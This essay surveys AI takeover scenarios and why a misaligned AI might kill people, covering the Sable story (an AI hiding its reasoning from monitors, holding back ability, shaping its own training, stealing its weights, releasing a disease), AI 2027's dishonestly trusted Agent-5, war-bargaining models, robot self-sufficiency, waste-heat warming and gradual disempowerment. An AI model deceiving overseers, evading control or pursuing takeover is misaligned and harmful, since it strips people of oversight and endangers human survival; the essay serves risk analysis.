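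The authors have also revised their dates, though this doesn't change how the takeover works. In July 2025 they moved their median estimate for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published in April 2025, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as summarised in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes power mostly by stealth. Its maker, Galvanic, runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable starts thinking in a way that Galvanic's monitoring systems weren't built to recognise. It has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, so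 it repeats certain thoughts, hoping that training will build them into every later copy. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

The plan works, and when Galvanic sells Sable to other companies, the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains Sable, run it on computers nobody is monitoring, and earn or steal money. They befriend lonely people, take remote jobs under false identities and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable doesn't kill everyone yet because it still needs people to maintain its data centres. Instead, it releases a disease that kills slowly enough for humanity to turn to AI for treatments, and to let AIs and robots replace the workers who die. About three years after that first night, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve itself safely. It soon becomes superintelligent,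 and humanity goes extinct.

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objects to the opening of the Sable scenario. In his *Book Review* (2025), he calls Sable's "parallel scaling", the ability to get much smarter by running on more chips at once, a deus ex machina. Most people who are moderately worried about AI expect many competing systems to improve over several years, but with parallel scaling, one AI goes from safe to dangerous overnight. If Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely, Alexander says, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have spent more time defending it.

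They defend the story's assumption that one AI would be ahead of the rest in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, part of the book's online supplement. ChatGPT had almost no rivals at first, although others were working on similar systems. A small difference can also have a large effect. A nuclear reaction that yields 0.98 new neutrons for each old one dies out, while one that yields 1.02 explodes. They suspect there is a similar threshold somewhere between today's AIs and ones that can develop their own technology, but they call this a best guess and say their argument doesn't depend on it. They would expect the same ending if several AIs reached that point together, but with more politics among the AIs.

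The story as written depends most on the sudden jump, but it could be told without one. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video retelling in which Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in ordinary text, much as current models do. The retelling is meant to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough for a takeover. But this Sable's owners would have a better chance of noticing a problem, since they could read at least some of its reasoning.

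Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents only the ending of this story as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They compare their prediction to playing chess against Stockfish, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources, as in chess, so that skill decides the result, but people would start with nearly all of the resources.

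Alexander thinks the theft and plotting are unnecessary, because people would give control of the economy to an AI that seemed useful. I find this route more believable, and it is roughly what *AI 2027* describes. In both stories, though, the AI has to keep people alive and working until machines can replace them.

### Why intelligence might not be enough

Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, replies that a much larger increase in brain size happened before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice, but Davis asks whether it might compare to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

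Grace wonders whether people became powerful mainly by getting better at storing and passing on knowledge. Humans 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no power stations. If so, a clever AI on its own is less frightening than Bostrom suggests. But AIs might be extremely good at sharing knowledge, while a person needs years of school to learn what others know. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a night of thinking by its fictional AI, Sable, to 200,000 brains with a shared memory.

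Sienicki and Sienicki have a chapter called "Why Intelligence Alone Is Not Enough", which separates intelligence from resources and from coordination. Their conditions for an AI to threaten humanity by itself include autonomy, access to outside systems, the ability to persist, and weak safeguards, as well as capability. They express the general worry as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is the AI capabilities that matter at time t, and C_control is society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt AIs. There is no agreed way to measure either, so we can't use the formula to judge when to be alarmed. The Sienickis point out that the gap could widen while safeguards were still more than adequate, or stay the same when it was already too wide. It worries me that companies have commercial reasons to supply much of what is on their list, since an AI that can work for days with access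 to email, money and code is more useful than one that can't.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known case against a sudden takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They focus on power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people have always gained it by using technology, which now includes AI. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to build products with each new method and then everyone else has to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it.

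Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. They add that an AI would have to perform well in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep it under control even if its values are wrong.

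The argument that adoption will be slow is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish it. *AI 2027* shows how an AI could earn trust dishonestly. Agent-5 does excellent work on every job so that it will be given bigger ones. Monitoring might still catch such an AI, as it caught Agent-5's predecessor in the story.

Experiments and construction take time even for a superintelligence, and *AI 2027* allows for this. In its scenario, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. They speed up progress in AI methods only fourfold, because much of the work is waiting for experiments and extra programmers help less and less. The robot economy takes about a year to double, compared with about twenty years for the world economy. *AI 2027* argues that this is reasonable because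 a car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. It compares the shift to a robot economy to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes.

Events in the book move much faster once Sable becomes superintelligent, and it develops factories the size of molecules in about a week. The book's reasoning is that tiny experiments are quick and can run in enormous numbers at the same time. That may be true, but nobody has built anything like these factories, and the objection about experiments applies most strongly to this part of the book.

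People could also use AI to fix security holes, watch other AIs and design better defences, and a government that saw a rival's project pulling ahead could sabotage its data centres. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a more secure internet and checks on what DNA laboratories make would help somewhat. But Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries protects people only if their AIs really work for them. If the AIs prefer to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on the strength of all AIs against all humans. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have those too, and that people can go from peace to fighting quickly when they see a chance to win.

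The success of a takeover depends a great deal on whether AIs from different companies would team up. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different aims but make a deal because neither wants a war with the other. An AI that liked people even moderately well could warn them instead, and one such AI in the right place might stop the takeover. None of these works can show which is more likely.

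### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, considered scenarios in which AIs operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that AIs did not yet have the abilities this would require, though they were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. It also warned that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested, so tests might miss dangerous abilities.

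AI models have quickly become better at hacking since then. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and a typical run with the newer model cost $168. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to find one. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, breaking into computers no longer looks like the speculative part of a takeover scenario.

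AI is also speeding up AI research, as *AI 2027* and Bostrom's second phase require. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *AI 2027*, AI makes progress in methods 50% faster in early 2026 and three times faster by January 2027. The two measures differ, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but reality is not obviously far behind the scenario. Even so, progress at twice the earlier rate is still far slower than a year of progress every week.

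Robots are further from what a takeover would need. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, in a proof of concept limited to that narrow job. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. An AI that got rid of people now would lose the workers who repair its power lines and make its chips, so it would probably stop running soon afterwards.

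## Killing people to stop them interfering

An AI that could run without people would still need a reason to kill them. People endanger an AI only through actions such as switching it off, bombing its data centres or building another AI. It could prevent these by disarming people, watching them closely enough to stop any revolt, or buying them off. It would have reason to kill them only if it expected killing to work better than these methods, or wanted them dead anyway.

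An AI might expect killing to help it win the takeover, hold on to power afterwards, or prevent people from building a rival superintelligence. Training might also have given it a wish to harm people. Apart from that wish, its reasons for killing mostly weaken as it gets stronger, because a very strong AI has safe alternatives to killing that a weak one lacks.

### Killing to win the takeover

An AI with only a narrow advantage has the most to gain from mass killing. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that killing most people would make the rest of its plan much more predictable. In a comment on Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano took a similar view of weak AIs. He suggested that a weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat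 meant to make them back down, or because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't interfere. He thinks the advantage of killing people would be a "rounding error" for a very powerful AI.

An AI would choose mass killing at this stage only if it believed that it might otherwise lose, that it could do without its victims, and that the deaths would weaken people more than they provoked them. Greenblatt doubts the last condition and cites *AI 2027*, where the AI gains power quietly for years. In that scenario, killing large numbers of people early on would have risked a strong response for no benefit, and by the end it made almost no difference to the AI's chances. Greenblatt also asks about the "marginal returns to death", since an AI that gains a lot by killing 30% of people might gain little more by killing 90%.

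Greenblatt compares takeovers to human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless because plotters do better by avoiding bloodshed. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want living subjects and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI need not care about either. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens, though he conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup. The comparison is most useful while the AI still relies on human allies, who might desert it after a massacre, and much less useful once it no longer needs them.

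The two sides might also make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, then by fighting

- the AI can expect p × (1 − d), and
- people can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d).

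If war would destroy a fraction d of the pot, the shares that the two sides can expect from fighting add up to 1 − d. That is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off. For example, if the AI has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, the AI can expect 56% of the original pot from fighting and people can expect 24%. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 56% and 76%.

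This works only if the two sides roughly agree on their odds of winning. If people in the example put their own chance at 60%, they expect 0.48 from fighting. The two sides' expectations then add up to 1.04, so no division of the pot can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such misjudgements are especially likely here, because nobody has fought a war like this and an AI's test scores don't translate into odds of victory. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

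A deal also needs trust, because AIs keep improving and one could accept a deal now, then demand better terms later. That gives people a reason to attack while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that expected an attack would have a reason to strike first. A compromise over an off switch is especially hard, because whoever gives way becomes weaker in the next dispute.

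Goldstein adds that once a war starts, it may be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so the two sides might have no obvious point at which to stop.

Goldstein restricts the model to AIs with roughly human levels of power, and says it doesn't apply to conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war and would lose almost nothing by fighting, people could bargain for at most about 0.1% of what was in dispute. Such an AI would have little reason to make concessions to people, but it would also have little need to kill them to win.

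### Killing to keep power

An AI that had already taken over would kill the survivors to stop them interfering only if it believed that they could still hurt it, and that killing them would take fewer resources or be more reliable than watching them. Greenblatt thinks an AI without complete control might slightly or significantly improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people.

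An AI would have some historical reason to worry about survivors. In the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that fighters in Vietnam and Afghanistan had outlasted a much better armed United States. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from easily suppressing an insurgency. An AI might not have those limits. It would also have an enormous capacity for thinking, and could use some of it to follow every person on Earth through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones.

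Shulman concludes that a revolt against such an AI would be hopeless. If so, the survivors pose little danger, and the AI has much less reason to kill them. An AI is most likely to kill people to stop them interfering when it has defeated the world's armies but can't yet keep track of the survivors.

### Preventing a rival superintelligence

Soares's essay gives another reason survivors could threaten a superintelligence. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to challenge the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building a surveillance system that catches every attempt while clever people try to get around it.

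One reply to the essay disputes that guarding people would be a large burden. It argues that several superintelligent police for each person would use modest energy compared with human bodies, and would rely on the same secure machines that protected everything else in the AI's society. As a rough calculation, eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 0.8 terawatts in total. If their guards needed ten times as much, that would be 8 terawatts, which is around 40% of all the energy the world uses today but only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. Constant surveillance could therefore be a serious burden for an AI that had just taken over, but trivial for one that had spread through the solar system.

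Even the newly victorious AI could save effort by watching hardware instead of people. Building a superintelligence would currently take huge numbers of advanced chips, and the AI would control the plants that make them. It could confiscate the chips and leave people free to talk about AI. This would no longer be enough if someone found a way to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, because the AI would then have to confiscate those too.

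Killing people would probably still take fewer resources than guarding them forever, as Soares says, because the AI would have to do it only once. But the AI could prevent a rival without killing everyone, since a few thousand survivors with no chip industry could not build a superintelligence for a very long time. A powerful AI would also save little by killing people instead of guarding them. Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

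Soares answered that the essay was about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. An AI like that would take whichever option used fewer resources, however small the difference. If it cared even slightly whether people lived, such a small difference might not be enough reason to kill them.

### An active wish to harm people

An AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself would not be satisfied with disarming or watching them. It would have reason to kill them if it believed that it could and that doing so was worth any setback to its other aims. A stronger AI of this kind would be more dangerous because it would have less to fear from trying.

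Such a wish could come from training. Because so much of training involves people, an AI might end up with strong preferences about humans in particular, and those preferences might be unkind. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, because he expects an AI that thought carefully about its aims to settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Christiano's list of ways an AI's preferences might conflict with human survival includes the possibility that AIs "may just not like humans very much".

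In a 2026 response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin says he thinks this debate treats AIs as too rational. When current AIs defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He suggests that a superintelligence might have a similar breakdown, perhaps after a physics experiment upset its understanding of the world, and set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

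An AI that broke down easily would probably struggle to carry out a long, secret plan, so people might catch it before it could kill many of them. This wouldn't protect people from an AI that stayed stable through the takeover and broke down afterwards. Nobody knows whether the lapses of today's chatbots will persist in much more capable systems.

### Failed attempts and wars between AIs

AIs that fail to take over could also kill many people. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt points out that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one will see an advantage in mass death. Stopping early takeover attempts could therefore save many lives, even if an AI eventually takes over whatever people do. The commenter who worried about slightly superhuman AIs thought the number of AIs mattered much less than the strength of the leading one, because almost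 any misaligned AI that still had to worry about people would benefit from killing them.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that war between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If keeping people alive delayed expansion by a few days, AIs that were all cooperating would lose almost nothing. But if they were at war, an AI that ignored human safety could get ahead of the others and end up with a much larger share of everything. People could then die because they were in the way or had something that one side needed, even if no AI had any interest in killing them. This case is on the border between the direct and indirect routes.

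Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Shulman suggests that AIs might avoid fighting because two that fight may both lose ground to a third that stays out. But he warns that the threat of mutual destruction might not deter an AI. Developers constantly create and delete copies of their models, so an AI might not mind losing most of its copies in a war if a few survived with the means to rebuild.

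### Why an AI would have to wait

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes watching for the moment when AIs no longer need human workers to survive. Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair power plants, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They would also have to solve problems nobody had prepared them for, such as pollution from their own factories.

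In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs might reach this point within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra published the same year. His median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20. He had once written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and six years later they still hadn't. To be useful, a robot has to be cheap and durable, which rules out a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out every week.

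Lee also worried about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that if every semiconductor worker vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AIs to do those jobs, and that more capable AIs could work out the missing details by trial and error. Demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to train AIs for this work.

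Part of the disagreement is about how many robots AIs would need. Cotra said that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she talked about AIs needing millions of bodies. Lee had 100 million or even a billion in mind. If companies started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after 13 to 14 years. This calculation leaves out breakdowns, which Lee expects to be the problem, and the possibility that AIs would speed up the doubling or invent something better than robots.

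An AI could take over long before it was self-sufficient, as Cotra acknowledges, and then keep people working. Its dependence on people would prevent extinction but might not prevent mass death. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AIs running. Ten million is about 0.1% of the world's population, so in principle an AI could kill more than 99% of people and still have that many workers. In practice, it would need the right workers in the right places. Lee points out that if AIs need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. The workers would also have to be willing to cooperate after a massacre, and somebody would have to feed them.

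As automation reduces the number of essential workers, this protection weakens. Cotra is particularly worried about the point when AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, since they might find enough willing helpers or force enough people to work.

### Whether a takeover would kill few people or nearly everyone

Levin expects the death toll from a misaligned superintelligence to be either fairly small or close to total. He puts a world where the AI keeps a tiny remnant of humanity in a kind of zoo in the same category as extinction. His main argument is that people would fight back. If an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately long before the last of them died. They would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them.

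Levin thinks the AI would need to care about people by a very particular amount for billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived. It would care enough to choose a non-lethal way of taking power, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. Greenblatt's account of coups suggests a simpler explanation, that an AI might avoid bloodshed during the takeover because that was the best way to win. And if people had already handed over their armies and factories, as they do in *AI 2027*, their resistance might be too small a threat to make exterminating them worthwhile.

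Levin also argues that societies protect people well until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low, but if they are overwhelmed and drug factories close, the death rate can suddenly rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. This is a good reason to expect sudden jumps in deaths. But genocides have usually left survivors, often because another army stopped the killers. No such army would exist after a complete AI takeover, so Levin's argument is stronger in that case than it would seem from past genocides alone.

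Levin uses airliner accidents to explain why middling death tolls are rare. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, he says, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. A plane can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but only a narrow range of them produces forces that kill about half the passengers. He thinks superintelligence is similar. An AI might be too constrained or too well-meaning to kill many people, or it might be able to kill everyone many times over, and he sees only a small range of abilities and aims between the two.

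The comparison leaves out two important differences. Passengers all go through the same crash, whereas people live all over the world and some are much harder to reach than others. Also, unlike a crash, an AI that kills in order to win can stop once it has won. This is part of why Greenblatt thinks partial death tolls are likely. Depending on what the AI needed, the takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. Failed attempts also make partial death tolls more likely, because they involve AIs strong enough to do great damage but too weak to take over.

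Levin's view is most plausible when the AI is hostile, already self-sufficient and far stronger than anyone who might stop it, because nothing would interrupt the killing. He therefore expects a takeover to kill a much larger share of people than Greenblatt does. If AIs try to take over while they are still fairly weak, or still need millions of people to run mines and chip plants, intermediate death tolls seem much more likely.

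## Killing people as a side effect of using resources

An AI that faced no threat from people and had no wish to harm them could still kill them all by taking or ruining what they need to live. A company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse kills the frogs without wanting them dead. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt suggests that industrial expansion could kill people by boiling the oceans, breaking down the biosphere for energy and materials, or taking the whole planet apart.

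People already run a lot of industry, and Earth is still habitable. Industry would have to grow enormously on or near Earth to threaten human survival.

### How fast industry could grow without workers

Today a new factory is useless without people to staff it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this need for workers keeps growth slow. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If AIs could do the thinking and robots the physical work, factories could produce their own workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

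Binder used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it kept the same production methods, used robots as workers and reinvested its output in more capacity. It would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new inventions, and he doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop the growth, since mining is only about 1% of output. Another essay, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that AIs directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then copy themselves at a similar rate to Binder's estimate, about once a year.

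A note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but does little to show how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables give only a maximum growth rate. If robots keep breaking down, as Timothy B. Lee expects, the economy would grow much more slowly. Governments might also forbid the build-out, though Binder replies that some country would allow the robots because they would make it vastly richer within a few years. After a takeover, governments could no longer stop the build-out, and an AI that wanted more of almost anything would have a reason to continue it.

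### A calculation of waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives a simple formula for the temperature increase.

As an illustration, take their figure for the world's energy use, 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours a year, which is about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, according to Freethink's *"Stopping climate change" is the wrong goal*, after reflecting about 30% of what arrives. The ratio is

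(1.2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 6,000.

Twelve doublings multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen multiply it by 8,192, so waste heat would overtake absorbed sunlight during the thirteenth doubling. Let x be waste heat divided by absorbed sunlight. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, and the formula becomes

warming = 288 × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1).

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming |
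|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | under 1 °C |
| 9 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 137% | 69 °C |

People would be in serious danger well before the thirteenth doubling. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C of warming, the planet could start to lose much of its water to space.

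Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and nine doublings would take more than three centuries. Binder expects electricity generation in a robot economy to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time. If it doubled every year after that, nine doublings would take 13 years and thirteen would take 17. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) discusses a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who assume growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. They calculate that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years.

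These figures are rough. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, and Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. The source of the energy is a bigger uncertainty. The calculation applies best to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed Earth anyway, and they add heat only because they reflect less light than the ground does. If perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the same formula gives about 27 °C of warming. But no crops could grow under them, so people would probably starve before the heat killed them.

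An AI would eventually have its own reasons to stop heating Earth, because computers and factories are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But machines can work in places far too hot for people, so Earth would probably become too hot for us before the AI had reason to stop.

### Biomass, sunlight and the planet itself

Plants and animals are also a source of fuel. In the 2023 essay about why an AI would kill people, Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. He argued that an AI could harvest both the biosphere and the sun. Even though the sun offers far more energy, burning the biosphere would still make sense as long as it gave more energy than the process used. And if the AI left every forest standing but enclosed the sun, everything on Earth would freeze.

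The argument is sound for an AI that cares about nothing on Earth, but the AI would gain little energy. By Soares's own figure, burning the living world would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, and an AI could do this only once. The land underneath would provide more energy over time, since solar panels could stand on it permanently.

Enclosing the sun would mean building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the sun and catch much or all of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote about the idea in 1960. Energy sources on Earth are tiny by comparison. Fusing all the deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, in the oceans would release about as much energy as the sun gives off in half a day. Collectors in space can also radiate waste heat without warming a planet.

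Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a schedule for building a swarm in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Machines would dig up Mercury and turn it into mirrors, and the power from the first mirrors would speed up the digging. Under their assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material moving in the last four. The finished mirrors would have enough area to cover a sphere around the sun at Mercury's distance, which is inside Earth's orbit.

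On that schedule, people on Earth would see almost no change in sunlight for 27 years. Sunlight would drop by a few percent in the 28th year and nearly disappear over the next three. Photosynthesis would stop and the surface would freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze. The builders would give up very little by leaving a gap for Earth. But they would have to keep it clear as collectors drifted and broke down, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to do so.

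Dismantling Earth would probably come even later. By a rough calculation, pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the sun gives off in a week. An AI could do it quickly only if it already had a swarm of solar collectors running, and by then anyone still alive on the surface would depend on the AI for light.

### Whether an AI would use space and leave Earth alone

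Some AI optimists argue that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky agrees that Earth is tiny by comparison, since it receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. He points out that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily give $77 to any particular stranger, but he won't do it just because he can afford to. Similarly, an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but it would still need some reason to do so, such as at least a faint wish for people to live.

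The expansion would start on Earth, where all the mines, power plants and chip factories are, and an AI would have to launch its first equipment from the ground. Nobody knows how much industry that would take. If the AI could send up a small factory that copied itself on Mercury, it might need only a few doublings on Earth, and the formula gives less than 1 °C of warming after six. If it needed a huge launch programme, it might go through nine or ten doublings. But getting into space early wouldn't by itself make Earth safe, because an indifferent AI could keep growing in both places, just as Soares says it could harvest both the sun and the biosphere.

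Resources are worth more to an AI the earlier it gets them, because it can use them to get more. If its economy doubles every year, a month's head start leaves it about 6% bigger at every later date while that growth continues. Over the very long run, any delay also puts some distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, so a patient AI would lose almost nothing. An AI that cared mainly about the next few years would lose much more. But Greenblatt notes that most such AIs would be less likely to take over in the first place, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won, and because they would be more willing to accept a deal.

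Competition between AIs makes the problem worse, as a war between them would. If two AIs have equally large industries that double every year, and one stops expanding for two years to protect people, the other's industry will become four times as large. Greenblatt adds that rapid growth would still happen if only some AIs wanted it, unless the others made an agreement with them or fought them. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* reach an agreement, but it does nothing for people.

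### Losing land, energy and food without a takeover

People could also lose the resources they depend on without any AI seizing power. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines AIs that become extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easy to count reported crimes, for example, but hard to tell whether people are safer. An AI rewarded for lower crime figures might hide police failures and suppress complaints. Investors would still own companies on paper, but when they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would only make them believe they were succeeding.

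People could fix these problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Many people would be getting richer for much of this period. Eventually people would have no real influence over where society was going, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to a takeover. Some AIs might seek influence for its own sake, and behave well because that is the best way to get it. Once society depended on AIs so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together, those AIs would have little reason to keep behaving. A war or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse. It could also happen quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that the machines ignore it. Carl Shulman complained in a comment that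 Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking the story had no robot armies. Shulman thinks AIs in both halves would end up with military power that people couldn't overcome.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could happen even if each AI did roughly what its owner asked. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies grow food and build houses because workers have wages to spend on them. If AIs do the work, most people lose their wages, and companies lose much of their reason to make what people need.

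This might not look like a disaster at first. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before AIs can do everything. Binder similarly expects that in the early years investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which could draw more people into factories and raise the price of physical goods.

Suppose a field produces $2,000 worth of wheat a year, and an AI company offers $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The owner will probably accept. The price of wheat would have to rise about tenfold to keep other fields growing it, just as the people who eat it were losing their jobs. The same could happen with energy, water and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think entertainment and drugs that make people feel good, among other things, might be cheap and plentiful while some necessities became impossible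 to get. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from AI taking over jobs to people being unable to afford to survive. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by making sure people's basic needs are met.

Governments might not step in to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. They point to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their people. Binder similarly writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with AI-controlled weapons might not face that risk.

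Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this process could plausibly end in human extinction, because it would be global and permanent and people need a lot of resources to thrive. This is the weakest step in their argument. A family that grows its own food on its own land doesn't need wages, and high prices alone wouldn't kill it. Somebody would have to take the land or ruin it. Waste heat from industry could ruin the land even if the family refused to sell it. So the slow version would probably kill everyone only if people lost the power to limit what industry does to Earth, as well as their jobs.

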